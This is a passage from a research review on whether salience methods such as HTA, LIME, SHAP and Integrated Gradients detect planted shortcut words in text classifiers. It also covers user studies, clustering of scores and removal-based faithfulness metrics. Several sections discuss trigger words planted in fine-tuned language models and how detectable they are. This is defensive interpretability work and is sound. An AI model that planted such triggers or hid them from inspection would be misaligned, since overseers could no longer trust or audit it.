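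The training set has 24,862 reviews. In the main experiments, each shortcut actor appears in about 72 of them (0.3%), whereas one in six examples in the data of Bastings and colleagues contained a planted shortcut. The test set has about 10,000 reviews, each in three versions, with the original actor, the Good actor or the Bad actor.

The model is GPT-2, a decoder-only language model from 2019. Such models read from left to right and predict the next token, so each token's representation can draw only on earlier tokens. The prompt contains the review and two options, A for negative and B for positive, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to choose the right letter. The average accuracy of four models was:

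| Review | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowers accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When each name appears in 1% of the training reviews, the models misclassify 93% to 99% of the negative reviews that mention the Good actor.

The models varied widely around these averages. At 0.3%, accuracy on negative reviews with the Good actor ranged from 16% to 56%. At 0.1%, or about 24 reviews per actor, the Good actor's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 15 points in two of the models and by less than one point in the other two. Each model had its own pair of actors and its own training run, so either could have caused the differences.

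Eshuijs and colleagues also varied the purity of the shortcut, which is the share of reviews containing the name that have the matching label. Idahl and colleagues call this productivity. At a frequency of 0.1% and a purity of 80%, misleading names still lowered accuracy by 4 points. GPT-2 can therefore learn the shortcut from about two dozen reviews containing the name, even if five of them don't have the matching label. But the salience experiments used only names with a purity of 100%. They test whether a method can find a rare shortcut that competes with the rest of the review, but not whether it can find one that is often wrong in the training data.

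### Tracing the name through the model

To find out how the name reaches the prediction, the researchers used the logit difference. For any vector $z$ inside the model, it is

$$\mathrm{LD}(z) = z \cdot (w_A - w_B)$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the vectors that turn the model's final representation into the logits for A and B. That representation is the sum of what all the model's components have added to it. Leaving normalisation aside, the logit difference of a component's output is therefore its direct contribution to the choice between the two letters.

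They then used a method called path patching:

1. Run the model on a positive review that names the Bad actor.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender, and store the output of each component.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace one component's output with the stored one, and measure how much the final logit difference changes.

If the change is large, that component carried information about the name. Across 200 reviews, the largest changes came from three attention heads in the last two layers, which the researchers call Label Heads. The most important one attended more to the shortcut name than to random names and pushed the prediction further towards a label. A second round of patching showed that the Label Heads depend mainly on the feed-forward blocks, especially the first. The researchers propose that these blocks retrieve features associated with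 the name, which the Label Heads then copy to the final position as evidence for a label.

This path accounts for a little over half of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1% with random names and 63.5% with the Bad actor. Patching only this path from the Bad-actor reviews into the random-name reviews lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 72.1%. In models trained on fewer shortcut reviews, more components were involved, and the most important head no longer distinguished shortcut names from random names.

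### Head-based Token Attribution

The researchers turned this finding into a salience method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It needs one run of the model and no gradients:

1. For each attention head, compute the logit difference of its output at the final position $T$. Keep the set $\mathcal{H}$ of heads for which its absolute value exceeds a threshold.
2. For each of these heads, take the representation $x_i^{l-1}$ of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$ and multiply it by the head's matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$, which determines what the head would pass on. The logit difference of the result shows which label this information supports, and how strongly.
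3. Multiply this by $A_{T,i}^{l,h}$, the attention that the final position pays to token $i$.
4. Add up the results for all the selected heads.

$$s_i = \sum_{(l,h) \in \mathcal{H}} A_{T,i}^{l,h} \cdot \mathrm{LD}\!\left(x_i^{l-1} W_{VO}^{l,h}\right)$$

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to "Sandler" and 30% to a comma, and the logit difference is 5 for "Sandler" and 0 for the comma. HTA multiplies attention by logit difference, so it scores "Sandler" 3 and the comma 0. Attention alone would make the comma look half as important as the name.

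But by the later layers, a token's representation also contains information about the tokens before it. In the rating "4/10", HTA gives "10" a higher score than "4" because the model has not processed both numbers until it reaches "10". The researchers consider this useful because it shows where the model made an intermediate decision. They also warn that if a model processes a whole sentence properly, the information may collect at the full stop, and HTA would then highlight the full stop.

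### Is the comparison with LIME and Integrated Gradients fair?

To compare the methods, Eshuijs and colleagues took 1,000 positive reviews and made two copies of each, one with the Bad actor and one with a random name. They then checked how well the absolute scores separated the shortcut name from the random names. One measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut name gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control name. The other was Cohen's d, the difference between the two mean scores divided by their pooled standard deviation:

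$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a $d$ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92 and a $d$ of 4 to 0.998. AUROC therefore hardly distinguishes between good methods, while $d$ still can. HTA and LIME had similar AUROC, both better than Integrated Gradients, and HTA had the highest $d$. The researchers plot these results as curves and don't give exact figures.

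Random names are sensible controls because some tokens stand out in any model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning changed a model's response to each token. Largely the same tokens stood out in two unrelated, harmless versions of the same base model (correlation 0.78), so a high score alone is weak evidence of a planted word.

However, comparing names only with other names doesn't show how they rank against the other words in the review. A method could have a perfect AUROC and still rank "dull" above the shortcut name every time. A developer who already suspected the actor could use such a method, but one who didn't would probably miss the name.

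The researchers also looked at reviews without planted names. They counted how many of each method's five top words were on a list of strongly positive and negative words, and used entropy to measure how widely the scores were spread:

| Method | Sentiment words found | Entropy of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| HTA | 29 | 3.47 |
| LIME | 29 | 4.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 16 | 5.26 |

HTA concentrates its scores on fewer tokens, which makes its highlights easier to read. That doesn't make them more faithful, because a method can highlight sentiment words that the model never used.

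One of these reviews complains about the cast of a vampire film and ends with "Rating: 4/10". HTA gives its highest score to "10". LIME scores "vampire" highest and Integrated Gradients scores "annoy" highest, and neither gives the rating much weight. The researchers count this in HTA's favour, but they didn't check whether the model relied on the rating. They could have changed the rating to "9/10" to see whether the prediction changed, much as Ross and colleagues did with a different classifier.

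The rest of that review is harsh, so removing the rating might barely change the prediction. In that case, a low LIME score for the rating would be correct. HTA's score could also be correct, because HTA measures what certain heads contribute directly, even if the other words would have been enough to produce the same prediction.

Integrated Gradients may also have had unsuitable settings. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* doesn't specify a baseline, although the choice of baseline made a large difference on BERT. The paper gives LIME's number of copies as 3,000 in one place and 1,000 in another, though either should be enough for two sentences. The comparison omits Grad-L2, the most reliable method on BERT. HTA had an advantage because the researchers designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same names. They say it still needs testing on other kinds of shortcut.

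The evidence that HTA selects the right heads is better. With those heads disabled, misleading names did an average of 6 points of damage instead of 30, and accuracy with the original actors changed by less than one point. This suggests that much of the shortcut's effect depends on the selected heads, and that the model can classify ordinary reviews without them. The experiment doesn't test the scores that HTA gives to individual tokens.

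### Shortcuts of varying strength

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted shortcuts, most of which leave the label partly uncertain even at full strength. In the simplest case, they removed "honestly" from a set of Yelp reviews and then put it back more often in reviews with high ratings. The probability of adding it depends on the number of stars and on a strength parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

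| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| $\lambda = 0.6$ | 0% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% |

Lowering $\lambda$ makes "honestly" less common and its absence less informative. If all ratings are equally common, 40% of the reviews with the word still have five stars, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Reviews without it never have five stars at $\lambda = 1$, but about 11% of them do at $\lambda = 0.6$.

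The researchers trained BERT on these reviews and tested it on two sets, one with the same pattern and one with the pattern reversed. At full strength, accuracy was 63.4% on the first and 36.4% on the second, so BERT had learned to use the word. They then computed SHAP values for 100 test reviews. The table gives the average value per token, where a positive number means that the token made the rating more likely:

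| Planted tokens | 1 star, full strength | 5 stars, full strength | 1 star, weaker | 5 stars, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "honestly" | −0.851 | 1.579 | −0.231 | 0.533 |
| Phrases such as "to be honest" | −0.221 | 0.332 | −0.022 | 0.080 |
| Country names | −0.106 | 0.193 | −0.028 | 0.160 |
| City names | 0.095 | −0.111 | 0.059 | −0.047 |

The country and city names come from another shortcut, in which each review begins with a statement of where the reviewer wrote it. Countries go with high ratings and cities with low ones. The places in the test set don't occur in the training set, so the model has to distinguish countries from cities to use the shortcut.

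The values have the expected signs and shrink when the shortcut is weaker. For the same two ratings, the averages for all other tokens are within 0.016 of zero. This is weaker evidence of success for SHAP than it appears, because positive and negative values cancel in an average. "Delicious" and "disgusting" could both have larger values than "honestly" in the reviews where they occur, and the average for ordinary tokens could still be zero. The table doesn't show how often "honestly" ranked first.

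The values also don't track how much the model relies on different kinds of shortcut. Reversing the pattern lowered BERT's accuracy by 27 points both for "honestly" and for the place names, but a country name raises the score for five stars by only 0.193, about an eighth as much as "honestly". Some names consist of several tokens, which lowers the average per token, and the absence of "honestly" can also mislead a model, an effect that no token's value can capture. A developer who compared only the size of the values would still underestimate the place names.

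Zhou, Tang and colleagues tested seven types of shortcut in all:

- **Occurrence:** a single term, a set of synonyms, or a category of words.
- **Style:** formal or casual language, or the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway.
- **Concept:** in ratings of how a beer feels in the mouth, whether the text also discusses its aroma or its appearance, or whether the aroma gets similar praise.

The researchers computed SHAP values only for the occurrence shortcuts. Highlighting tokens could not show the two style shortcuts themselves, because style is a property of the whole text. A method might highlight "Hark" in a review rewritten in Shakespeare's style, but that word is only one sign of the style, and the model might recognise the style without it. BERT clearly used style, because its accuracy on Yelp fell from 60.4% to 33.3% when they reversed the link between authors and ratings. The concept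 shortcuts are easier to notice, because a developer who sees "incredible smell" highlighted as the reason for a good mouthfeel rating can tell that something is wrong.

Text length is another shortcut that doesn't correspond to any single token. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), Integrated Gradients highlights a region around the point where a text passes the critical length, and no single word stands out.

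### Why there is no longer one correct ranking

In ActorCorr, the Bad actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, so it changed the prediction in at least 30% of them. In many of the others, the prediction stayed positive despite the name. It is hard to say whether a faithful method should rank "Sandler" above "wonderful" in such a review, but precision@k would count any ranking that didn't put the name first as an error.

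Zhou, Booth and colleagues, who ran the beer-review experiments with "a" and "the", worked out how much credit a planted feature should get when the original content also helps. As before, they keep each label with probability $r$, flip it otherwise, and plant a feature that matches the new label. Let $M$ be the planted features, $O$ the original ones, and $a(F)$ the expected accuracy when only the features in $F$ are available. With two groups of features, the Shapley value of the planted group is

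$$v(M) = \tfrac12\bigl[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\bigr]$$

and $v(O)$ has the same form with the two groups swapped. For a perfect classifier, $a(M)$ and $a(M \cup O)$ are both 1. Without any features the accuracy is 0.5, and with only the original ones it is at most $r$ (for $r \geq 0.5$). The planted features' share of the total credit is then

$$\frac{v(M)}{v(M)+v(O)} = 1.5 - a(O) \;\geq\; 1.5 - r$$

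At $r = 0.5$, when the labels are random, the planted features should get all the credit. They should get at least 70% at $r = 0.8$ and at least half at $r = 1$, but their share could be higher because the model may ignore the original content. Any share from 70% to 100% is therefore acceptable at $r = 0.8$, so the test becomes less demanding as the data become more realistic.

The bound also assumes that the planted feature alone is enough for perfect accuracy. An ordinary word that often predicts the wrong label should sometimes get much less credit. If a model is right 80% of the time from the planted word alone, 90% from the rest of the review, and 95% from both, the formula gives the planted word 39% of the credit. Its rank still depends on how the other 61% is divided. The planted word should come second if all of that belongs to a single word such as "awful", but first if it is spread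 evenly over twenty words. The credit is also an average over the whole dataset, and the right share for one review may be quite different.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues tested the bound on 120 image classifiers, all more than 95% accurate. When the planted feature was a watermark, its share of the SHAP scores fell as $r$ rose, as expected. For blurring, brightness changes and other manipulations, SHAP showed no such trend, although it is designed to approximate Shapley values. They didn't run this test on text.

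### Planted words in generative language models

No published test appears to have trained a generative model newer than GPT-2 on data where an ordinary word predicts the label only some of the time, and then checked how salience methods rank that word. Zhou, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on their shortcuts, and these models also learned them. Reversing the pattern for "honestly" on Yelp lowered the F1 score of Llama 2 13B from 0.72 to 0.16. But the researchers computed SHAP values only for BERT and for a variant of BERT designed to resist shortcuts. Two newer tests use generative models, but their planted words determine the output.

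A generative model can produce any token, so one has to choose which output to explain. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) measures how much each input token favours the chosen answer over a specific alternative. ActorCorr does much the same, using the difference between A and B.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid the choice by fixing the output. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to reply with a single special token whenever the prompt contains a trigger word, and to answer normally otherwise. A second version follows the rule more reliably but is worse at other tasks. The table shows the average share of the scores that fell on the trigger word, which can be negative because the scores are signed:

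| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The perfect score for removing one token at a time is almost guaranteed if the output depends on one word, because only removing that word changes the output. The scores on the first version may be low partly because the model follows the rule less reliably.

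Lee and colleagues also report shares rather than rankings. LIME could give the trigger the highest score in every prompt and still have a share of 0.367, because small errors on many other words add up. Integrated Gradients' share of 0.040 is harder to explain this way. Lee and colleagues suggest that the straight path from the baseline to the input is unsuitable for text, because the points between two tokens don't correspond to real text. They used a blank baseline and don't report results for others.

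Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, planted a rule in the prompt instead of the training data. He tested five models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, all built on the generative model Qwen3.5 and adapted to return a probability for each permitted answer. Each model was given routine medical notes that it would normally rate as less than 2% likely to be an emergency. The question included a rule that a note counts as an emergency if it contains certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". In some of the 86 cases one word was enough, in others two words both had to be present, and in others any one of two or three words was enough.

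The last kind is difficult because removing one code word leaves another that still triggers the rule. Delaunay illustrates the problem with two warning signs in a medical note. Removing one lowers the logit from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. In the 28 cases of this kind, Kernel SHAP identified the interaction between code words 57% to 82% of the time with probabilities, depending on the model, and 89% to 100% with logits. Using logits instead of probabilities made little difference when the rule required both words.

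Because the rule is in the prompt, an experimenter can test a model without training it, and the low starting probability makes it easy to check that the model follows the rule. But the method removes words only from the note, so the question, which specifies the code words, stays intact and the rule is always in the model's input. "Sandler", by contrast, influences GPT-2 only through what it learned from its training reviews.

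## Can people and clustering tools discover a planted shortcut from salience scores?

People can discover some planted words from salience scores without knowing what to look for, but in a small user study with film reviews they missed more than half of the planted words. A clustering program that pooled the scores of many sentences did better, putting all the sentences with a planted pair of words, and no others, into one group.

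Precision and mean rank can't measure whether salience scores help someone discover a shortcut, because computing these metrics requires already knowing the planted token, "zeroa". A developer who doesn't know the token has to notice a suspicious word among the highlighted words, guess that it is a shortcut, and check the guess.

### A user study with planted words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted three kinds of words in IMDB reviews and trained BERT classifiers on the results:

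- **Adjectives:** they inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "bizarre", into each positive review.
- **First names:** they replaced names in positive reviews with one of six common names, such as Jacob or Emma.
- **Pronouns:** they kept male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones, and changed the rest to "they", "them" or "their".

In the test reviews, these words no longer predicted the label. Nine graduate students who worked on language processing or machine learning each did three tasks, with a different kind of planted word and type of explanation each time. In each task, they saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified, and had to name the planted words and the label that went with them. They knew the shortcut consisted of specific words. They could type in their own texts and see what the model predicted.

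One type of explanation was a set of influential training examples, meaning whole reviews from the training data that had strongly affected the prediction. Another was Integrated Gradients, applied to the misclassified review. The last was training-feature attribution, which highlights words inside the influential training examples. The averages were:

| Explanation | Accuracy on planted words | Accuracy on their label | Texts tried on the model | Minutes spent |
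|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training-feature attribution | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most participants who saw whole training reviews gave up early. The other two explanations gave participants possible shortcuts to test, which probably explains why they tried more texts. Some of their successes may have come from experimenting with the model, so the accuracy doesn't measure the effect of the highlights alone. A group with access to the model but no explanations would have shown how much experimenting helped, but the study didn't include one.

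### How training-feature attribution works

Salience methods normally score the words of the text that the model is classifying. Training-feature attribution scores the words of the training examples behind the prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues illustrate it with a harmless tweet, "yo! that's sick", which a model calls toxic because it has learned to treat exclamation marks as a sign of toxicity. The method has these steps:

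1. Score each training example $z$ by its influence $I(t, z)$ on the prediction for the test text $t$. The influence estimates how much the prediction would change if $z$ counted for more in training. An exact calculation is very expensive, so the researchers use an approximation that considers only BERT's last layer.
2. Select the examples with the highest and lowest influence. One of them might be the toxic tweet "shut up!".
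3. For each token $i$ of a selected example, compute the gradient of the influence with respect to the token's embedding $x_i$:

$$g_i = \nabla_{x_i} I(t, z)$$

4. Average the numbers in $g_i$ to get the token's score. If "!" has an extreme score, the influence of "shut up!" on the prediction is sensitive to the exclamation mark.
5. Show the examples with their highlights, or count which words most often have the top score.
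6. Change the suspected words in some texts and see whether the predictions change.

The averaging in step 4 is a weak point, since Bastings and colleagues found that the mean gradient identified a planted word in BERT far less often than Grad-L2 did. The user study did not include Grad-L2 highlights, and participants might have done better with them than with either kind they saw.

Training-feature attribution can also expose patterns that highlights on the test text can't. Some models that judge whether one sentence follows from another tend to answer yes when the second sentence reuses words from the first. In the test set researchers use to expose this tendency, the second sentence contains only reused words, so any highlight in it would fall on one. The second sentences in the training data also contain new words, so a highlight on a reused word is informative there. In two versions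 of the method that select training examples by their similarity to the test text, the top word was a reused word 72% and 81% of the time, compared with 17% for random words. In the version from the user study, the rate was only 38%.

That version did much better on the ratings in IMDB reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took 100 reviews that contained a rating and checked whether a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words. This was true for 98% of the reviews, compared with 78% for Integrated Gradients. But even replacing the rating with the opposite extreme changed only 38% of the predictions. A rating can matter without deciding the prediction, so the 98% isn't necessarily wrong, but such a list doesn't prove that the rating decided a particular case.

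### What nine participants can support

The gap between whole training reviews and highlighted words is probably real. Nine people average 3.7% if one person finds two of six planted words and the other eight find none.

The gap between 31.6% and 47.0% is much less certain. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report only averages, not how much the participants' results varied. In a simple test that counts how many people did better with each method, at least eight of the nine would have to do better with the same one to pass the usual 5% threshold. A split of seven to two or wider would happen by chance about 18% of the time.

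The researchers randomly paired explanations with kinds of planted word for each participant. This avoids deliberate or systematic favouritism, but with nine people it can easily leave the comparison unbalanced. Each explanation should be paired with each kind of word three times on average. There is only a 27% chance that training-feature attribution was paired with the pronouns exactly three times, and a 14% chance that it was paired with them five times or more.

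This imbalance would matter if some words were easier to find than others, and they probably were. With six adjectives and ten reviews, each adjective appears only once or twice on average, so a participant would rarely see the same one highlighted repeatedly, whereas pronouns such as "he" and "his" can recur in nearly every review. The paper doesn't give the accuracy for each kind of word. With nine participants, a fixed rotation could have assigned every combination exactly three times.

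The participants also had two advantages over most developers. They knew there was a shortcut, and the reviews they saw were ones the model had misclassified in a test set where the shortcut no longer worked. If a developer's test data contain the same shortcut as the training data, the model will usually get those texts right, so its mistakes are unlikely to reveal the shortcut. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest caveat to their approach is that it needs a good validation set.

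### Pooling the scores of many texts

Instead of asking people to read highlights one text at a time, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, grouped texts by the words that mattered most to the model. They tested the idea on SST2 sentences with a token-in-context rule. A quarter of the original sentences were decoys with a single special word, and the BERT model classified all the sentences with a complete pair correctly. For the test sentences that the model labeled 0, they did the following:

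1. Score every token with Grad-L2.
2. Build a vector with one entry for each token in BERT's vocabulary. The entry is the token's score in this sentence, or zero if it doesn't occur. If it occurs more than once, use its largest score.
3. Keep the five largest entries and set the others to zero.
4. Scale the vector to length 1, since scores from different sentences aren't directly comparable.
5. Group the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of several cluster centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.

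Suppose, for simplicity, that each sentence's vector has only two entries above zero. One sentence has 0.6 for "contoken" and 0.8 for "zeroa", and another has 0.8 and 0.6 for the same tokens. Their vectors are about 0.28 apart. A third sentence, with 0.6 for "dull" and 0.8 for "slow", is about 1.41 away from both. The two sentences with the planted pair therefore tend to end up in the same cluster, whatever other words they contain.

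With either three or 20 clusters, one cluster contained exactly the 227 sentences with the planted pair. The description of the data implies that the test set also contained decoys. If so, clustering separated sentences with the complete pair from decoys with only one special word, which is harder than spotting an unusual word.

Ebert and colleagues then tried the method on real data, using 2,500 IMDB reviews that a model had classified as negative. In four of five clusters, words like "terrible" and "boring" had the highest average scores. In the fifth, the highest-scoring tokens were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". About 98% of the reviews in that cluster contained a numerical rating.

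The table compares this with other ways of turning a text into a vector. Precision is the share of a cluster's texts that contain the shortcut, and recall is the share of all texts with the shortcut that are in the cluster. Both are for the cluster with the highest precision, out of three on the planted data and five on IMDB:

| Vector | Planted pair: precision | Planted pair: recall | IMDB ratings: precision | IMDB ratings: recall |
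|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-L2 scores | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Word embeddings weighted by Grad-L2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients scores | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| BERT's final summary vector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Average word embedding | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Association of words with the predicted label | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

BERT's classifier makes its prediction from the summary vector. This vector did as well as Grad-L2 on the planted pair but failed on the ratings, perhaps because by the last layer all confidently negative reviews look much alike, whatever made them negative. With 20 clusters, one consisted mostly of reviews with ratings, but it contained only 21% of all such reviews. Word associations failed on IMDB because a token such as "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so it is only weakly associated with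 either label.

Even the Grad-L2 cluster contained only half of the reviews with ratings. Most of the other reviews with ratings had at most one digit among their top five words. Either the model relied less on the rating in those reviews or Grad-L2 missed it, and one can't tell which without changing the ratings.

The planted-pair test also makes the clustering program's task somewhat easier, because picking the cluster with the highest precision requires knowing which sentences contain the shortcut. A developer without that knowledge would have to recognise the cluster from its top words, which is easy when they are "contoken" and "zeroa" and fairly easy when they are digits. A cluster of actors' names might look less suspicious. Ebert and colleagues interpreted the clusters themselves and did not test whether other people could.

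### Why pooling helps

If "3" has a high score in one review, the developer can't tell whether the model uses ratings in general or reacted to something odd in that review. A cluster of more than a hundred reviews with highlighted digits is much better evidence that the model follows a general rule.

Pooling can also compensate for an unreliable salience method. Suppose a method ranks the planted word first in only 30% of the texts that contain it. Someone looking at one text will probably miss it. Over 227 texts, the word comes first about 68 times, while an ordinary word that occurs in 5% of the texts can come first at most 11 times. This may be why clustering with Integrated Gradients scores still put 85% of the planted pairs into one cluster, although the method often missed one of the two words when Bastings and colleagues tested it on BERT.

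Pooling doesn't help find a word that the method nearly always ranks near the bottom. The vectors also contain no information about word order, so "zeroa" before "onea" looks the same as "onea" before "zeroa". A developer who clustered the texts for each label separately might find the same two words at the top for both labels and suspect that their order matters. Ebert and colleagues note that their vectors can't reveal rules about text length or a token's position either.

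### Missed shortcuts and false alarms

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found that salience maps for ordinary images did not reliably reveal a model's reliance on a planted signal. The maps also often highlighted a visible signal when the model didn't use it. In their study of 200 people, participants who weren't warned about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject a faulty model, whichever type of explanation they saw.

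Correct highlights may not be enough either. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people judged whether image classifiers were ready for sale. The salience maps highlighted the planted backgrounds, and most participants noticed that this was the wrong part of the image. Their recommendations still varied widely, and some would have sold the model.

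In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute the broader conclusion that such explanations are ineffective. They trained 100 models with a shortcut and 100 without, then trained another program to tell from an explanation which kind of model produced it. With salience maps of simple shapes, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the shortcut, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps therefore contained information about the shortcut that a person might not see. But they trained the program on explanations from models already known to have that shortcut, so it isn't a ready-made detector of unknown shortcuts.

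No text study appears to have measured how often people or clustering tools report a shortcut in a model that has none. Neither the user study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues nor the clustering tests included such a model. Bastings and colleagues train a second model on the original data, which could be used for this test. One could show people highlights from both models on the same texts and count how often they report "zeroa" as a shortcut in the model that never learned it.

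The closest substitute is to check suspicious words one by one. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used pooled scores to look for unknown shortcuts in a hate-speech classifier for tweets, and identified ten candidates, including "white", "the" and the exclamation mark. Masking each candidate in tweets that contained it changed 5% to 33% of the predictions, depending on the word, while masking a random word changed 1.8%. By that standard, none of the ten was an obvious false alarm, although equally common words would have made a fairer comparison than random ones.

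A word can matter to a model without being a shortcut. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a model may use a watermark to cancel unwanted variation in an image, even if the watermark contains no information about the label. A developer who sees a salience method correctly highlight the watermark could therefore be wrong to conclude that the model had learned a shortcut.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for text shortcuts without salience scores. A language model proposes patterns, such as the presence of a negation, and writes a small program to detect each one. For each pattern that is statistically linked to a label, a language model edits the pattern out of some texts while preserving their meaning. The pattern counts as a shortcut only if the classifier's probability for that label then drops. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, nine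 of ten patterns passed this test for BERT and six passed for RoBERTa.

Ravuru and Srivastava's method flagged no shortcuts in film reviews. They consider this the correct result, but one of their two review datasets was IMDB, where other researchers had already shown that similar classifiers rely on ratings. The method may therefore have avoided false alarms on film reviews but missed a real shortcut.

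## Do other tests of faithfulness rank the methods in the same way?

Other tests give the same rankings as planted-token tests for some methods but not for others. In planted-token tests, Grad-L2 does better than Gradient times Input on BERT but usually worse on the LSTM. A test that removes words and retrains the model gives the same result. But on transformers, LIME or Integrated Gradients often does much better than the plain gradient in removal tests, and the plain gradient comes last in a test built on adversarial examples.

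### Removing words from a trained model

The most common tests remove the words that a method ranks highest and record how far the predicted probability falls. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compare six such metrics. The two best known are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label for text $x$, $x_{-q}$ the text without its top $q$% of words, and $x_{q}$ the text with only those words. With $q$ taking the values 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50,

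$$\text{comp} = \frac15 \sum_q \bigl[p(x) - p(x_{-q})\bigr], \qquad \text{suff} = \frac15 \sum_q \bigl[p(x) - p(x_{q})\bigr]$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words it ranks as important should greatly lower the probability of the model's prediction, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should largely preserve that probability. Both metrics assume that the probability changes because the model has lost information, not because the shortened text is strange.

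Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, computed both for BERT and DistilBERT on three datasets. The results for BERT on SST2 were:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients, multiplied by the input | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.22 | 0.27 |
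| Integrated Gradients, not multiplied | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The gradient beat Gradient times Input on both metrics in all six combinations of model and dataset, which matches the planted-token result for BERT. LIME also beat the gradient by a large margin, which differs from the planted-token tests, where both methods find a single planted token almost every time.

One likely reason is that some methods give signed scores and others don't. Suppose a model gives "a charming and fun but slow movie" a 90% probability of being positive, and 97% without "slow". The output is sensitive to "slow", so an unsigned gradient score may rank it near the top. Removing it raises the probability, which lowers comprehensiveness. LIME gives "slow" a negative score and ranks it last. Neither ranking is wrong, because the gradient score orders words by how much they affect the output, while LIME orders them by how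 much they support the prediction. A test with a planted token doesn't reveal this difference, since the token supports the prediction and also outweighs every other word. LIME may also do better on comprehensiveness because it removes words to compute its own scores.

Shortened texts pose a more serious problem because they can be unlike anything the model saw in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, imagine a BERT model that learns to classify single words. To score a word, one replaces it with the mask token and compares the outputs. But the model never saw a lone mask token in training, so its output for one depends largely on settings such as the random starting values. The score then partly reflects arbitrary details of training, which people don't expect of an explanation.

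Their remedy is to add a copy of every training text with most of its words removed, so that such texts become familiar to the model. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. It also requires training a new model, so it can't fix a test of a model that a developer has already deployed.

Hase and colleagues also searched directly for the sets of words that score best on the two metrics. Of all the methods they tried, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, only their own search procedure consistently beat random search. This result casts doubt on the metrics as well as the methods, because a program can do well on a removal test by looking for words whose removal has a large effect, even if that effect comes from the odd text left behind.

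### Removal tests that contradict one another

Chan and colleagues give an example in which two removal metrics rank two methods in opposite orders. A convolutional network, which reads short runs of words, classified the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive. They compared four methods by sufficiency and by the smallest share of words, removed in order of importance, that changes the label. LIME came last by sufficiency and first by the label-change metric, while word omission, which scores each word by the drop in probability when only that word is removed, did the reverse. The two results are compatible because removing LIME's top words could change the label quickly even though those words alone didn't sustain the prediction.

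To find out which metrics to trust, Chan and colleagues measured what they call diagnosticity, the probability that a metric prefers the more faithful of two explanations. Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so they paired the output of a salience method with random scores and assumed that the method was better. Over 8,000 pairs per dataset and model, they found:

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
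|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% |
| Share of words removed before the label changes | 68% | 64% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8% | 10% |

The metric in the last row mostly produces ties, which is why the result looks far worse than a coin toss. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so both explanations usually get a zero.

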